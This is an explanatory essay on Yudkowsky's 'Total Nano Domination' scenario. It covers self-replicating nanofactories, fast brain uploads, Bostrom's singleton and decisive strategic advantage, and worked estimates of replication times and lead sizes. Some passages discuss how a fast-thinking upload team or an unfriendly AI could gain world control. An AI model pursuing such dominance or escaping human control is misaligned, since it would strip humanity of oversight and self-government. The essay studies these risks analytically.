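# Fast Minds, Nanotechnology and the Possibility of a Single Dominant Power

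## The scenario and the terms it uses

Writers on future technology have long asked whether a single group could dominate the world by developing some new technology slightly before everyone else. One detailed version of the question combines two technologies that nobody has yet built: factories that make copies of themselves, and software that thinks as a person does but thousands or millions of times faster. Today, a country that is a month behind in some industry is at little disadvantage. If factories doubled in number every day, or if researchers did a year's work every hour, a country a month behind might never catch up.

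Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, set out this version in his essay "Total Nano Domination" on 27 November 2008. It was one post in a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an artificial intelligence could improve itself very quickly and leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the essay with the comments the two men exchanged under it.

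### Factories, minds and head starts

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing that would build products by placing atoms or molecules with precise control. The word "nanotechnology" is broader. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that it also covers carbon nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunnelling microscopes, but that none of these allows programmable manufacturing of large objects, which is the capability relevant here.

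A nanofactory would be a general-purpose machine that makes things this way, including more nanofactories. *Looking Forward*, a chapter on the Foresight Institute's website, compares it to an ordinary automated plant, with conveyor belts and robot arms, but a million times smaller and a million times faster. An artist's impression in a magazine article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, shows one that would fit on a desk. Tiny machines inside it would join molecules into parts, then join those into larger and larger parts.

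Closure is the share of its own parts and inputs that a manufacturing system can make for itself. A factory with 99% closure still depends on outside suppliers for the last 1%. Doubling time is how long a growing stock of factories, goods or weapons takes to double. If a nanofactory and all its copies each copied themselves once a day, there would be 128 machines after a week and about a million after twenty days. Lead time is the time between a group reaching a given capability and its nearest rival reaching it. With daily doubling, a rival one week behind would own one machine when the leader owned 128, and the ratio would stay at 128 to 1 for as long as both kept growing at that pace.

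The fast minds in the story are uploads, software emulations of particular human brains. Hanson and Yudkowsky also call them "ems". Hanson had described the idea in a 1994 article for the magazine Extropy. Researchers would take a brain apart, record each small unit along with its state and connections, and run a model of the whole on a computer. He compared this to moving a program to a new kind of machine, which a programmer can do without knowing how the program works if he understands the language it is written in. An upload might therefore arrive before anyone knew how to write an intelligent program from scratch.

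An upload's speed-up is how many times faster than a human brain it runs, and its subjective time is clock time multiplied by the speed-up. At a speed-up of 10,000, an hour on the clock is nearly fourteen months for the upload, and at a million, a day is about 2,700 years. How fast the first uploads run depends on the computers available. A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power already in place when the software that can use it first works. With a large overhang, the first working upload could run very fast or in a very large number of copies.

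### Yudkowsky's story in two stages

Yudkowsky started with computers because they looked like a counterexample. People use computers to design better computers, yet no country has turned an early lead in computing into control of the world. Hanson had made this point two weeks earlier with the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team set out to build tools that would help it build better tools, and it produced remarkable things without displacing anyone.

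Yudkowsky attributed this to dependence on outsiders. Someone writing better software still buys chips from Intel and power from the electric company, and can't improve either. The day before, he had given a numerical example. If a group creates 1% of the progress it uses and finds a way to do that share 50% better, it gains half of one percent, while the other 99% of the progress it uses also reaches its competitors. A nanofactory would reduce this dependence because its parts would be atoms, which are everywhere and have no manufacturing defects. If it could also build solar cells, it would have its own power. Improvements made by a group that owned one could, in principle, compound within the group.

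The first group to build self-copying machines would not necessarily win, because it would still have to design weapons and a means of governing. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups in the race, one of them a week ahead. He briefly concluded that the leader would win, then withdrew the conclusion because a week might be nowhere near enough. Closure also comes by degrees. If twenty-five countries are racing, sharing some results and hiding others, no country will suddenly have self-replication while the rest have nothing. When the leader's machines can live off raw materials from the environment, other countries will have machines that need prepared feedstock, and everybody will still have nuclear missiles. Yudkowsky expected a gradual ascent mainly because design is difficult. Programmers control every bit in a computer and still spend enormous effort making the bits do what they want, and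 he expected matter to be no easier to work with.

In the first stage, no state gets a sudden military advantage. Yudkowsky questioned whether this world is safe. He wondered what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence expected Russia to have self-replicating machines within a year, or vice versa.

The second stage begins in a world that has survived the first. Full nanotechnology exists, many parties trade designs, and no one does more than a fraction of the engineering. States are now racing to make reliable uploads. One team succeeds first, by a day in one version (in another, a state gets an improvement fifty minutes before the others). Its uploads are sane enough to work on their own defects, while the rivals' uploads still have seizures and lose their memories. Because nanocomputers are already plentiful, the first good uploads run at perhaps 10,000 times human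 speed. Within an hour they may have raised that to 100,000, and within another hour to a million. The team could publish everything and let the others keep up, but it would have to trust that none of its partners was withholding a technique.

The scenario depends mostly on the order in which the technologies arrive. If uploads came first, while computers were slow, a faithful upload running at a hundredth of human speed would give its owner no special advantage. Yudkowsky said that the scenario would then be averted, unless someone very quickly succeeded in making the slow minds smarter.

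Hanson's reply under the post shows how easily a reader can confuse the two stages. He asked whether the one-day story assumed factories with a doubling time well under a day, so that the leader could build more uploads than all the other teams combined. Yudkowsky answered that what mattered was the amount of computing already available, not production, and that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity, "or something like that", should be enough. He gave no calculation for the cubic metre. The exchange makes clear that the first stage depends on doubling time and the second on hardware overhang, so evidence against very fast factories leaves much of the second stage unaffected.

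### Why he told it

Yudkowsky did not expect any of this to happen. He called the upload race a wrong turn that people should avoid, and said he didn't believe in the world he was describing, which seemed to him too much like the present one after so much technological change. He expected a worse outcome, in which someone would use such powerful computers to produce an unfriendly AI by brute force (one whose goals leave out human welfare), and the world would end soon afterward. He also warned readers, halfway through, that a story made of many specific details can go wrong at any one of them.

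The story was meant to make the general claim that "as optimizers become more self-swallowing, races between them are more unstable." An optimizer is anything that searches for better designs or plans, such as a firm, a state or a mind. It is self-swallowing to the degree that it makes its own inputs, first its supplies and then its research.

He argued for the claim by imagining future technology sent to the past. He guessed that if someone in 1950, even the Soviet Union, received a modern computer, they could not conquer the world with it, because the computer can't make more computers. If they received a nanofactory with a library of designs for fusion generators and surveillance bacteria, they might. If they received a nanofactory with one upload living inside it, the world might end in about five minutes.

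His more everyday example was a laboratory report of a battery that is 50% better. Today most people forget such a report, because a working product needs a new factory and often never comes. If anyone could rebuild everything at once, a defence minister who heard the same news would have five minutes before every enemy weapon contained the new battery. An improvement that made uploads think 50% faster would also speed up the search for the next improvement.

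This claim is fairly modest. Yudkowsky allowed that such a world could be stable, but said it would need stronger stabilising forces than ours has. The gifts from the future illustrate well how much power a self-sufficient machine would hold, but they assume that one party alone receives the finished machine, and he argues in his own first stage that nobody would. The battery example is better in this respect because it starts with rivals who are roughly equal.

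### Where the parts came from

The popular idea of molecular nanotechnology goes back to Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler was already worried about speed. In a passage that appears in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, he warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. However, this would be an accident that benefits nobody. Hanson's 1994 article added the uploads and discussed wages and population at length, but it described nothing like a conquest.

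Gubrud introduced armed rivals into the scenario in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. He argued that self-replicating production would make a confrontation between equal powers unstable, though he thought it unlikely that any nation would gain a decisive lead.

On 8 September of the following year, 1998, Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, sent a mailing list a short message that combined nanotechnology with uploads and contains most of Yudkowsky's second stage. In its "nanotech-uploading argument" (Bostrom 1998, in *Singularity*), people first get a general-purpose molecular assembler, then use it to upload the best human brains and build computers for them. Bostrom relied on Drexler's sketch of a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing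 power of a brain. After one day, each upload would have lived more than two thousand years, and because the uploads would run their own molecular laboratory at molecular speeds, they would not have to wait for human assistants. The message doesn't describe a race or a losing side. Bostrom was arguing about how soon a technological upheaval would come, and who would own it afterwards came up in his other messages that year.

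In a January 1999 reply to someone else's scenarios in the same message archive, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that if complete nanotechnology arrived all at once, the winner could take over the world without much trouble, whereas primitive nanotechnology would bring unstable competition and wars fought with half-finished weapons. He thought it would start primitive. Nine years later he still expected nanotechnology to develop gradually, but he was now willing to suppose that this might be the peaceful route.

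### The singleton

The usual name for the end state, one power with no rivals, is Bostrom's "singleton", a term he borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with one member. In another message of 8 September 1998, *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as a power with no external competition, constrained only by physics and its own standards. In November, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a really good definition and added that a singleton need not be a single mind.

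The lasting definition of a singleton came later, in Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002. The paper defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. Its powers would include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

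A world dictatorship would meet this definition, and a democratic world republic could too. So would a superintelligent machine that no one could threaten or thwart, even if it only guaranteed security and the people living under it hardly noticed it. Bostrom also counted cases without a government. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, or if a moral code spread everywhere because its followers rewarded one another for keeping it, he would call the result an agency in the broad sense, and a singleton. World government is therefore only one type of singleton, and a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. They also share a danger, because if one goes bad, there is no better-run neighbour to overtake it or take in its refugees.

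Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not". The 1998 version of the thesis was that a permanent singleton would form in the non-distant future, while the 2005 version requires neither permanence nor an early date. In support, he pointed to the long growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies, and to technologies such as reliable lie detection that would make central control easier. He noted that cryptography might make it harder. The historical trend is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since the growth of political units has so far reduced the number of rivals at the top but never left just one.

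The opinion lends Yudkowsky's story only limited support, because a treaty that every nation joined over the next five centuries could make the singleton hypothesis true without any conquest. The story depends on one particular route, which Bostrom also mentions, in which an agency gets far ahead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology and then uses its superiority to stop the others from catching up. Such a lead is called a decisive strategic advantage if it gives its holder enough technology and resources to achieve complete world domination. Having this advantage does not by itself make a state a singleton, since the state might decline to use it.

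### What has to hold

A head start can lead to control of the world by this route only if growth is fast compared with the lead. A one-week lead means little if factories take a year to double. The lead also has to last, which it won't if rivals are already most of the way there, or if they can buy, copy or steal what the leader has. The leader's output has to include weapons or surveillance tools that work against opponents who have nuclear missiles and some nanotechnology of their own. In the second stage, faster thought has to produce faster progress, which it may not do where the work consists of waiting for an experiment to finish. Finally, the leader has to turn its superiority into control and then maintain that control.

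Each stage needs only four of these five. The first doesn't require uploads, and the second doesn't require fast-growing factories if the computers already exist. If each of the four had an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold about 41% of the time. They aren't really independent, though, because uploads that do a year of work in an hour could spend that year designing the weapons.

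## How fast self-replicating factories could multiply

A factory that builds copies of itself adds more factories each week than the week before, because every copy also builds copies, while a workshop that makes chairs adds the same number of chairs every week. The advantage of a head start then depends almost entirely on how long a factory takes to copy itself.

### The value of a lead

Suppose two groups each start with one factory and each group's stock of factories doubles over each period d, but the follower starts a time L after the leader. At time t, the leader owns 2^(t/d) factories and the follower owns 2^((t−L)/d), so the leader has 2^(L/d) times as many. This ratio does not depend on t, so it stays constant while both groups keep growing, even though the gap in the number of factories keeps widening.

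With a lead of one week and a doubling time d of one year, the exponent is 7/365 and the leader has about 1.3% more than the follower. If d is one week, the leader has twice as much. If d is one day, the ratio is 128 to 1, as in the earlier example. World output now doubles about every 15 years, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. At that rate, a one-week lead gives the leader less than 0.1% more.

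To be ten times as large as its rival, a group needs a lead of about 3.3 doubling times. That is about 3.3 years if both double every year, or 3.3 days if both double every day.

This reasoning depends heavily on two assumptions, that both groups start with the same stock and that growth continues at the same pace. A follower that starts with four factories instead of one cancels a lead of two doubling times, so a large industrial country might make up for a late start if its existing plants can build the first machines. A one-kilogram machine that doubled every hour would outweigh the Earth in under four days, so growth has to stop at some point. Once the leader stops growing, the follower begins to catch up, unless the leader has already taken whatever resource ran out.

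Growth may slow long before that. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, replicators wear out, suffer damage, or switch to other work once there are enough of them. A country that wants weapons has to use some of its factories to make them instead of more factories. If it puts only a fifth of its output into new factories, its doubling time is five times as long.

### Drexler's estimates

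Drexler first estimated the copying time in *Engines of Creation* (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*) by dividing the number of atoms in the machine by the number it can place per second. He added up the atoms in the arms, tape readers, chemical processors and a simple computer (about 100 million for the computer alone) and got fewer than 150 million. He assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. At a million atoms per second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is close to what a bacterium needs in good conditions. Ten hours is enough for 36 doublings, so one machine would become about 69 billion.

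The proposal depends on copying because a single machine of this size is too slow to make anything large. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a later engineering study, notes that one fabricator placing a million atoms per second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. Building the gram in an hour would take roughly 14 trillion fabricators. One machine could multiply to that number in 44 doublings, which would take about 12 hours at 1,000 seconds per doubling.

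Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a more factory-like design. Fixed machines called mills, each repeating one operation, make blocks up to about a thousandth of a millimetre across, and programmable arms assemble the blocks into products. The system weighs about a kilogram and fits on a desktop. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calculates that it could copy itself in about an hour if it has complete closure. Without complete closure, it could grow only as fast as it received the parts it can't make.

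At the other extreme, *Nanosystems* also contains a "minimal assembler" with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it could tolerate one error in every 100 million operations. If each operation places one atom, about four in five copies would have no errors. More mature systems would make one error in 10^15 operations, but a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so even at that error rate a desktop factory of that mass would have some 50 billion atoms out of place. It would have to keep working with faulty parts and detect which ones they were. Yudkowsky found most of the book's assumptions suitably cautious, but he objected to Drexler's assumption that a failed component fails visibly, at once and without side effects, which software bugs rarely do.

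### What would slow them down

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) is the most careful attempt to find the physical limits. Robert Freitas, then a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, examined the accident Drexler had warned about, in which tiny replicators eat the biosphere. He estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and need about 100 seconds to copy itself. Without obstacles, one replicator and its copies could turn all living matter into replicators and waste in about two hours, and the rest of the paper examines the obstacles that would slow them.

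Shortages of raw materials could slow replication. Existing designs for nanomachines are between 3.7% and 8% sulphur by weight, but the human body, which Freitas used as a stand-in for living matter, is only about 0.2% sulphur. A replicator might therefore take 19 to 41 times longer to make each copy because it would have to collect enough sulphur. Freitas thought that better designs could avoid most of the shortages. A lack of energy is harder to overcome through design. Living matter can supply both carbon and fuel, but ordinary rock has almost no usable energy, so replicators that live on rock would need sunlight.

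Heat is the strictest limit. Following Drexler, Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of product this way releases about 100 megajoules. The Earth can radiate only so much extra heat at a given temperature, which caps how many kilograms the replicators can make per second. After they reach the cap, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. In one of his examples, replicators that copy themselves every 100 seconds can heat the planet to an average of at most 27°C. They reach the cap after converting only 0.001% of living matter. The remaining 17 doublings, which would otherwise take about 20 minutes, take seven months. If the replicators keep the warming to about 4°C, the whole process takes around 20 months.

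Drexler thought the energy cost could in theory fall to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which would shorten these times by a factor of a thousand. Freitas replied that nobody had a design that could do it.

These limits are much more reassuring about accidents than about arms races. If each kilogram of product takes 100 megajoules to make, the 4°C limit still allows about 100,000 tonnes of product per second, more than a thousand times the rate at which the world makes steel today. A state could dominate its rivals long before the heat from its factories became a problem.

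Self-replicating factories would run short of power first. A one-kilogram factory that copies itself in an hour at 100 megajoules per kilogram needs about 28 kilowatts and must shed the same amount of heat. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a nanofactory cooled by fluid full of tiny capsules of ice. After 30 hours of doubling, one factory would become about a billion, which together would use more power than humanity does now. To keep multiplying at that rate, they would have to build power plants just as quickly.

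Suppose the factories ran on solar panels that turn 10% of an average 200 watts of sunlight per square metre into work. If a factory and its panels together weighed one kilogram per square metre of panel, it would need 58 days to collect the energy for one copy. To copy itself in a day, it could weigh at most 17 grams per square metre, about a fifth of the weight of office paper. This limit doesn't rule out daily doubling on sunlight, but meeting it would be hard for a factory that contains robot arms and a chemical plant.

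### Where the two days come from

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that Freitas had calculated that some replicators could spread through the Earth in two days, even on what he considered highly conservative assumptions. The only calculation in Freitas's paper that gives two days is for "gray dust", airborne machines that live on sunlight and air and multiply until they block out the sun, without converting the biosphere into anything. Starting from a single machine, the two days would cover about 91 doublings, at roughly half an hour each.

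Dust avoids the weight problem because each machine, with a radius of just 275 nanometres, has a large surface for catching sunlight relative to its mass. Freitas gave it a rounded copying time of 2,750 seconds, which was optimistic. His own formula for solar power gives about 3,700 seconds in the strongest sunlight he considered and 14,700 in the weakest, and it doesn't account for night. With those copying times, the two days become roughly three to eleven.

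Freitas also assumed that each part of a half-built machine starts contributing to the work as soon as it is ready. If a machine has to be finished before it can start copying, as he expected in practice, the estimate rises from two days to nearly three. He also left out the time the dust needs to travel. Elsewhere in the paper, he calculated that replicators carried by the wind from a single release site would take about 30 days to cover the globe. With 100 evenly spaced sites it would take three days, and with 10,000 it would take six hours, but someone would first have to deliver the replicators to those sites.

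The chemistry is even more doubtful. Only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen are common enough in air, so the machine would have to consist almost entirely of these four elements. Freitas checked three published designs and found that these elements made up 91% of one but less than 40% of each of the other two. He called such a replicator very difficult but theoretically possible. Hal Finney, a programmer who discussed the paper on a mailing list the same month, found the idea "pretty questionable" because most of the larger designs needed some heavier atoms.

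The two-day figure is a real result, but most of its assumptions favour the dust. The figure is also for a machine that would be of little use to a government, because it would destroy farms the government presumably wants to keep. It doesn't support the idea that a factory able to make tanks or computers could spread as fast.

### Whether anyone can build them

All of these figures depend on molecular nanotechnology working. The best-known dispute about whether it could was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules called buckyballs. *Chemical & Engineering News* published their exchange on 1 December 2003, and a later edition of *Engines of Creation* reprints the magazine's introduction to it.

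Smalley had argued that a machine would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a chemical reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would hold reactive molecules in the right position and let ordinary chemistry form the bond, much as enzymes do. Smalley then asked how this could work outside water, where enzymes operate, and pointed out that the chemistry of life doesn't produce steel or silicon chips.

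I think Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, since cells build large molecules without them. But the example of enzymes doesn't show that hard, dry machinery can build diamond without fingers.

The US National Academies reached a similar position in a 2006 review requested by Congress. The reviewers accepted that theorists could do the calculations, but found that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions such systems could perform, how often they would make errors, how fast they would run or how much energy they would waste, all of which affect the doubling time.

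Drexler (2013) restated his case in *The physical basis of high-throughput atomically precise manufacturing*. He argued from familiar principles that nanoscale devices can bind and position reactive molecules, and that programmable machines can direct a sequence of reactions at chosen sites. He also cited computer models of stiff structures, which he took to show that factory-style systems could do this at high volume. Such models are the main evidence that nanofactories are feasible. Researchers have moved single atoms with the tip of a scanning microscope since 1989, when a team at IBM spelled out the company's name in 35 xenon atoms, and in 2016 a group in Delft used the method to store a kilobyte of data. These experiments show impressive control, but the microscope is a large instrument that can't make any of its own parts, and nobody has yet built a nanofactory.

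A materials scientist raised a more practical objection in *For FAI*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong. Moving an atom means breaking strong bonds, the forces on it change in complicated ways with every neighbour, and the equations become much harder to solve as particles are added. The scientist compared the task to building a Lego model by shaking the box while blindfolded.

Several readers replied that living things already replicate quickly. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 25,000 moving parts and can double in 20 minutes. A biologist in the discussion agreed that life is a wonderful example of replication, but said it is a different technology. Cells string together a few dozen kinds of standard units in water, with frequent mistakes and a constant supply of energy. Another reader pointed out that birds would have been a poor guide to jets. The biologist answered that jets depend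 on concentrated fuel and a large industry, which birds lack.

This last exchange matters for a race between states because a state has fuel and a large industry, so its factories wouldn't need to survive in the wild. One participant described machines, organised like a modern mine, that run on electricity and purified ingredients and copy themselves no faster than bacteria, and thought this would be revolutionary enough.

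But the computer scientist Nick Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, suspected a basic trade-off between a replicator's speed and its generality. He observed that bacteria copy themselves quickly only because other organisms make their food, and that the simplest truly self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows very slowly. He also thought it possible that no arrangement of, say, 10 million carbon atoms can copy itself in practice. If he is right about the trade-off, it would especially weaken the conquest scenario, which needs machines that are fast, self-sufficient and able to make almost anything.

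### A slower route through robots

Factories could also begin to copy themselves without molecular machinery. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, sets out a path that starts with existing technology. It assumes that AI can already do the thinking part of any job about as well as the best people.

At first, AI directs human workers. It might watch them through cameras and microphones, give each one advice in real time and reorganise whole firms. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work would multiply physical output by about two, better-run firms by about three, and office workers moving into manual jobs by about two, for a total of roughly ten times today's output. This gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

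Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories start to build robot factories. The initial doubling time can be estimated in two ways. The first uses American manufacturing, which each year produces value equal to a little under half of its physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of about two years if all of that output became new capital, and better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four. The second uses a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. New factories are expensive and slow to build, which raises this estimate to a year or two, but cheap AI labour then lowers it again.

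They settle on a doubling time of about one year, though in one place they write "a few years". Both methods use a machine's price to measure how hard it is for other machines to make. This is reasonable for a first guess, but it could hide a part that no robot can produce quickly. The world's robots are multiplying much more slowly for now, and their most recent doubling took six years.

The third stage is nanotechnology, or at least very small machines. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so the authors expect these machines to eventually double in days or weeks too. They also extrapolate from the way costs fall as production grows. The middle version of this calculation gives a doubling time of a few hours by the time robots have used up the available sunlight. The cautious version gives a few days. The aggressive version gives less than a second,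 which is a good reason not to rely on the method.

*The Industrial Explosion* calls the animal figures an upper bound on speed. A reader asked why, since engineers often outdo evolution, and one author agreed that the term was wrong. Engineers might build machines that replicate faster than a fruit fly, or a machine as simple as a fruit fly might be unable to rebuild an economy. He also noted that the analysis assumes people reinvest everything the robots make. Today they reinvest about 20%, and at that rate each doubling would take five times as long. A government in an arms race could force the share up, but weapons would compete with new factories for the same output.

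Past growth gives a rough check on whether such speeds are plausible. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Robin Hanson describes three periods of steady growth, in which the human economy doubled every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Each change made growth between about 60 and 250 times faster. Another change of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two earlier jumps are too few to predict a third with confidence, but they show that today's growth rate isn't fixed. In a later conversation, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling every week.

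The table applies the lead formula to these estimates, with three days standing in for the fruit fly.

| What doubles | Source of the estimate | Doubling time | Advantage from a one-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output today | IEEE Spectrum | 15 years | 0.09% |
| The world's robots, most recently | Forethought | 6 years | 0.2% |
| Early robot factories | Forethought | 1 year | 1.3% |
| Machines as fast as rats | Forethought | 6 weeks | 12% |
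| Machines as fast as fruit flies | Forethought | 3 days | 5 times as much |
| Desktop nanofactory | *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* | 1 hour | Growth hits a limit within the week |

In a close race between countries with robot factories, growth alone therefore wouldn't produce a winner, at least at first. A country would need a three-year lead to have eight times its rival's stock, and if both reinvested only a fifth of their output, that lead would give it about one and a half times its rival's stock. A one-week lead would matter only if the machines doubled in days, and the only proposals for doubling that fast depend on very small machines that nobody has built.

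## Why nanotechnology might arrive by degrees

In Yudkowsky's race between 100 groups, a one-week lead looks decisive only if a group either can self-replicate or can't. His main objection to this, in his debate book with Hanson, was that closure, the share of itself that a system can make, comes by degrees. A system can make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from a supplier.

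### What partial closure is worth

Suppose a factory costs $1 million when outside suppliers make all its parts, and the parts it can make for itself are nearly free. Closure is the share of the parts, by cost, that the factory makes itself, so each copy needs (1 − closure) × $1 million of outside spending. The last column of the table shows how many copies a group could make in a year if it spent $100 million on outside parts.

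| Closure | Outside spending per copy | Copies per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,000,000 | 100 |
| 25% | $750,000 | 133 |
| 50% | $500,000 | 200 |
| 90% | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | $10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100% | nothing | no limit from outside spending |

Unless the factories can make 100% of their own parts, the group's growth depends on outside supply. If chip makers can deliver enough chips for 10,000 factories a year, the group adds 10,000 factories a year, however quickly it makes the other parts. The number of factories then grows in a straight line instead of doubling. The group can sell its products and order more chips, but in the long run it can't grow faster than the chip industry. The chip makers can also sell to its rivals, or stop selling to it.

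Going from 90% to 99% closure cuts the cost of a copy by a factor of ten, the same factor as going from zero to 90%. For the same outside spending, a country at 99% would get ten times as many factories as a country at 90%, so countries could all be improving smoothly and still be far apart in output.

If every country halved the share of its factory's cost that came from outside parts each year, a one-week lead would make the leader's copies only 1.3% cheaper. But a real factory has a finite list of parts, so progress could still end in a jump. In Yudkowsky's own example, the last part a group learns to make is an expensive chip. If that chip accounts for a tenth of the factory's cost, closure rises from 90% to 100% on the day the group learns to make it.

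Chips would be hard to remove from the list of parts that must be brought in, though. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a 1980 NASA study of self-copying factories on the Moon, which found that making a missing part means adding machines, and those machines can also have parts the factory can't make. The designers also had to check that the factory could make enough of each part, fast enough. Other studies of manufacturing in space concluded that 90% to 96% closure was attainable, meaning a factory could make that share of what it needs. Engineers call the remainder "vitamin parts", after vitamin C, which people need but their bodies can't make.

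At 96% closure, a lunar factory would need 25 times less material from Earth. This is the same calculation as in the table, but using weight instead of cost. The difference matters because chips are very light and expensive, so a factory that makes 96% of its parts by weight might still have to buy a large share of them by value. The equipment that makes chips is also enormous compared with the chips. At one chip a minute, a machine of several tons would take about 24 days to produce its own weight in chips.

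Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote the survey, thought that molecular machinery would escape this problem. Drexler's design for a molecular arm has about 4 million atoms in some 50 parts, and an arm that places a million atoms per second could assemble its own mass in about four seconds. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a project to design and eventually build a nanofactory, intended to use only diamond-like components that the factory could make. If one process makes every part, there is no separate chip industry to depend on. However, the four-second figure covers only the arm, which also needs a supply of reactive molecules and a computer to guide it.

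### The last one percent

In a discussion on an engineer's blog, selenite0 (2004), Chris Phoenix claimed that the last 1% of closure would cut the cost of each feature of a product at least a thousandfold. Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and author of *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, gave no derivation. In the cost model above, a drop that large requires self-made parts to cost no more than a hundred-thousandth of what suppliers charge. If they cost 1% of the suppliers' price, going from 99% to 100% closure only halves the cost of a copy.

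The blog's author, an engineer named Karl, answered that the first closed system would copy itself slowly and make worse products than dedicated factories. He called it "an existence proof, not a transformative device." He also argued that each new copy of Phoenix's design would be useless until it had about 200 kilowatts of power and a large cooling plant, so copying the nanofactory itself might take only a small fraction of the total time. Phoenix expected the factories to make solar collectors for power and thin cooling devices, but he had not calculated how much the cooling plant would weigh.

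Karl's point about power and cooling concerns closure, because a factory that can copy everything inside its own walls still depends on whoever supplies the rest. He accepted that a useful self-copying factory would follow after some learning, but the two men disagreed about how long the learning would take.

### Hanson's five scenarios

Hanson had tried to separate the mild forms of nanotechnology from the radical ones several years before the debate. His *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, written for a 2003 workshop on nanotechnology's social effects, describes five scenarios, each adding an assumption to the one before. He thought the conservative ones were more likely.

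He began with atomic precision, in which manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. This might bring cheaper computers and sensors, and perhaps tiny medical implants, but the social effects would depend on the product. He then added general plants, which can make many kinds of goods and displace most specialised factories, much as general-purpose computers displaced most special-purpose signal processors. Specialised plants would work faster and waste less. General plants would replace them only if mass production made them cheap enough, and they could switch between products easily enough, to outweigh these advantages.

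In the third scenario, local production, small general-purpose factories in or near people's homes do most of the manufacturing. They would have to find and repair their own faults with almost no human help. In the fourth, over-capacity, these factories are so cheap that they sit idle most of the time, as home computers do. Making one more chair would then cost little beyond energy, materials and waste disposal, and most of the money would go on design, marketing and regulation, as it does with software and music.

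Only the last assumption, that a plant can copy itself in much less than a year, gives anyone a sudden lead. Hanson conceded that such self-reproduction could give the first company or military power to achieve it a "large and sudden, and hence destabilizing, cost advantage". The size of the advantage would depend on how much production cost just before self-reproduction was achieved. Its suddenness would depend on how quickly the plants copy themselves, how far ahead the first group is, and whether it has designs for products that exploit the lower cost. An abstract that Hanson posted to a mailing list a few weeks before the workshop mentioned only the earlier costs and the copying time. Yudkowsky later stressed the two conditions that Hanson added, the length of the lead and the lack of designs.

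In the same mailing-list discussion, Hanson (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, addressed the condition about earlier costs, suggesting that if self-copying plants are much harder to design than ordinary general ones, many ordinary ones may already exist when the first self-copying plant appears. The new plant would then compete with goods that were already cheap. The robot factories that come before nanotechnology in the forecast in *The Industrial Explosion* would have a similar effect.

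Hanson also noted that manufacturing made up only about 15% of what consumers paid for most goods, and physical capital only about a third of that. Making the machines free would therefore save about 5%. Phoenix objected that full automation would also save labour, as well as transport and storage costs at every stage of the supply chain. Another problem with the 5% is that it measures the saving on the goods people buy now, while a state that could double its factories every week would want to make far more.

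### Could there be a nanofactory that can't copy itself?

Phoenix's main reply was that Hanson's ordinary nanofactories would never exist. According to Phoenix (2003), in *Social Implications of Nanotech*, existing tools could at best build one working machine less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. Building a second by hand would take almost as much effort as the first, and building a kilogram of them would be impossible. Instead, the first machine would have to make one twice as large, which would make another twice as large, and so on. Reaching a cubic millimetre would take about 30 doublings, and reaching a cubic metre about 60. By the time a nanofactory was big enough to be useful, machines of its kind would therefore already have built more of themselves.

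He thought these doublings would be fast. At a month each, 60 of them would take five years, and someone would surely design a quicker machine in that time. In an interview that year, Phoenix estimated that a crash programme could build the first molecular fabricator in four or five years and a nanofactory about three months later (Rawstern, 2003, *All About Bootstrapping*).

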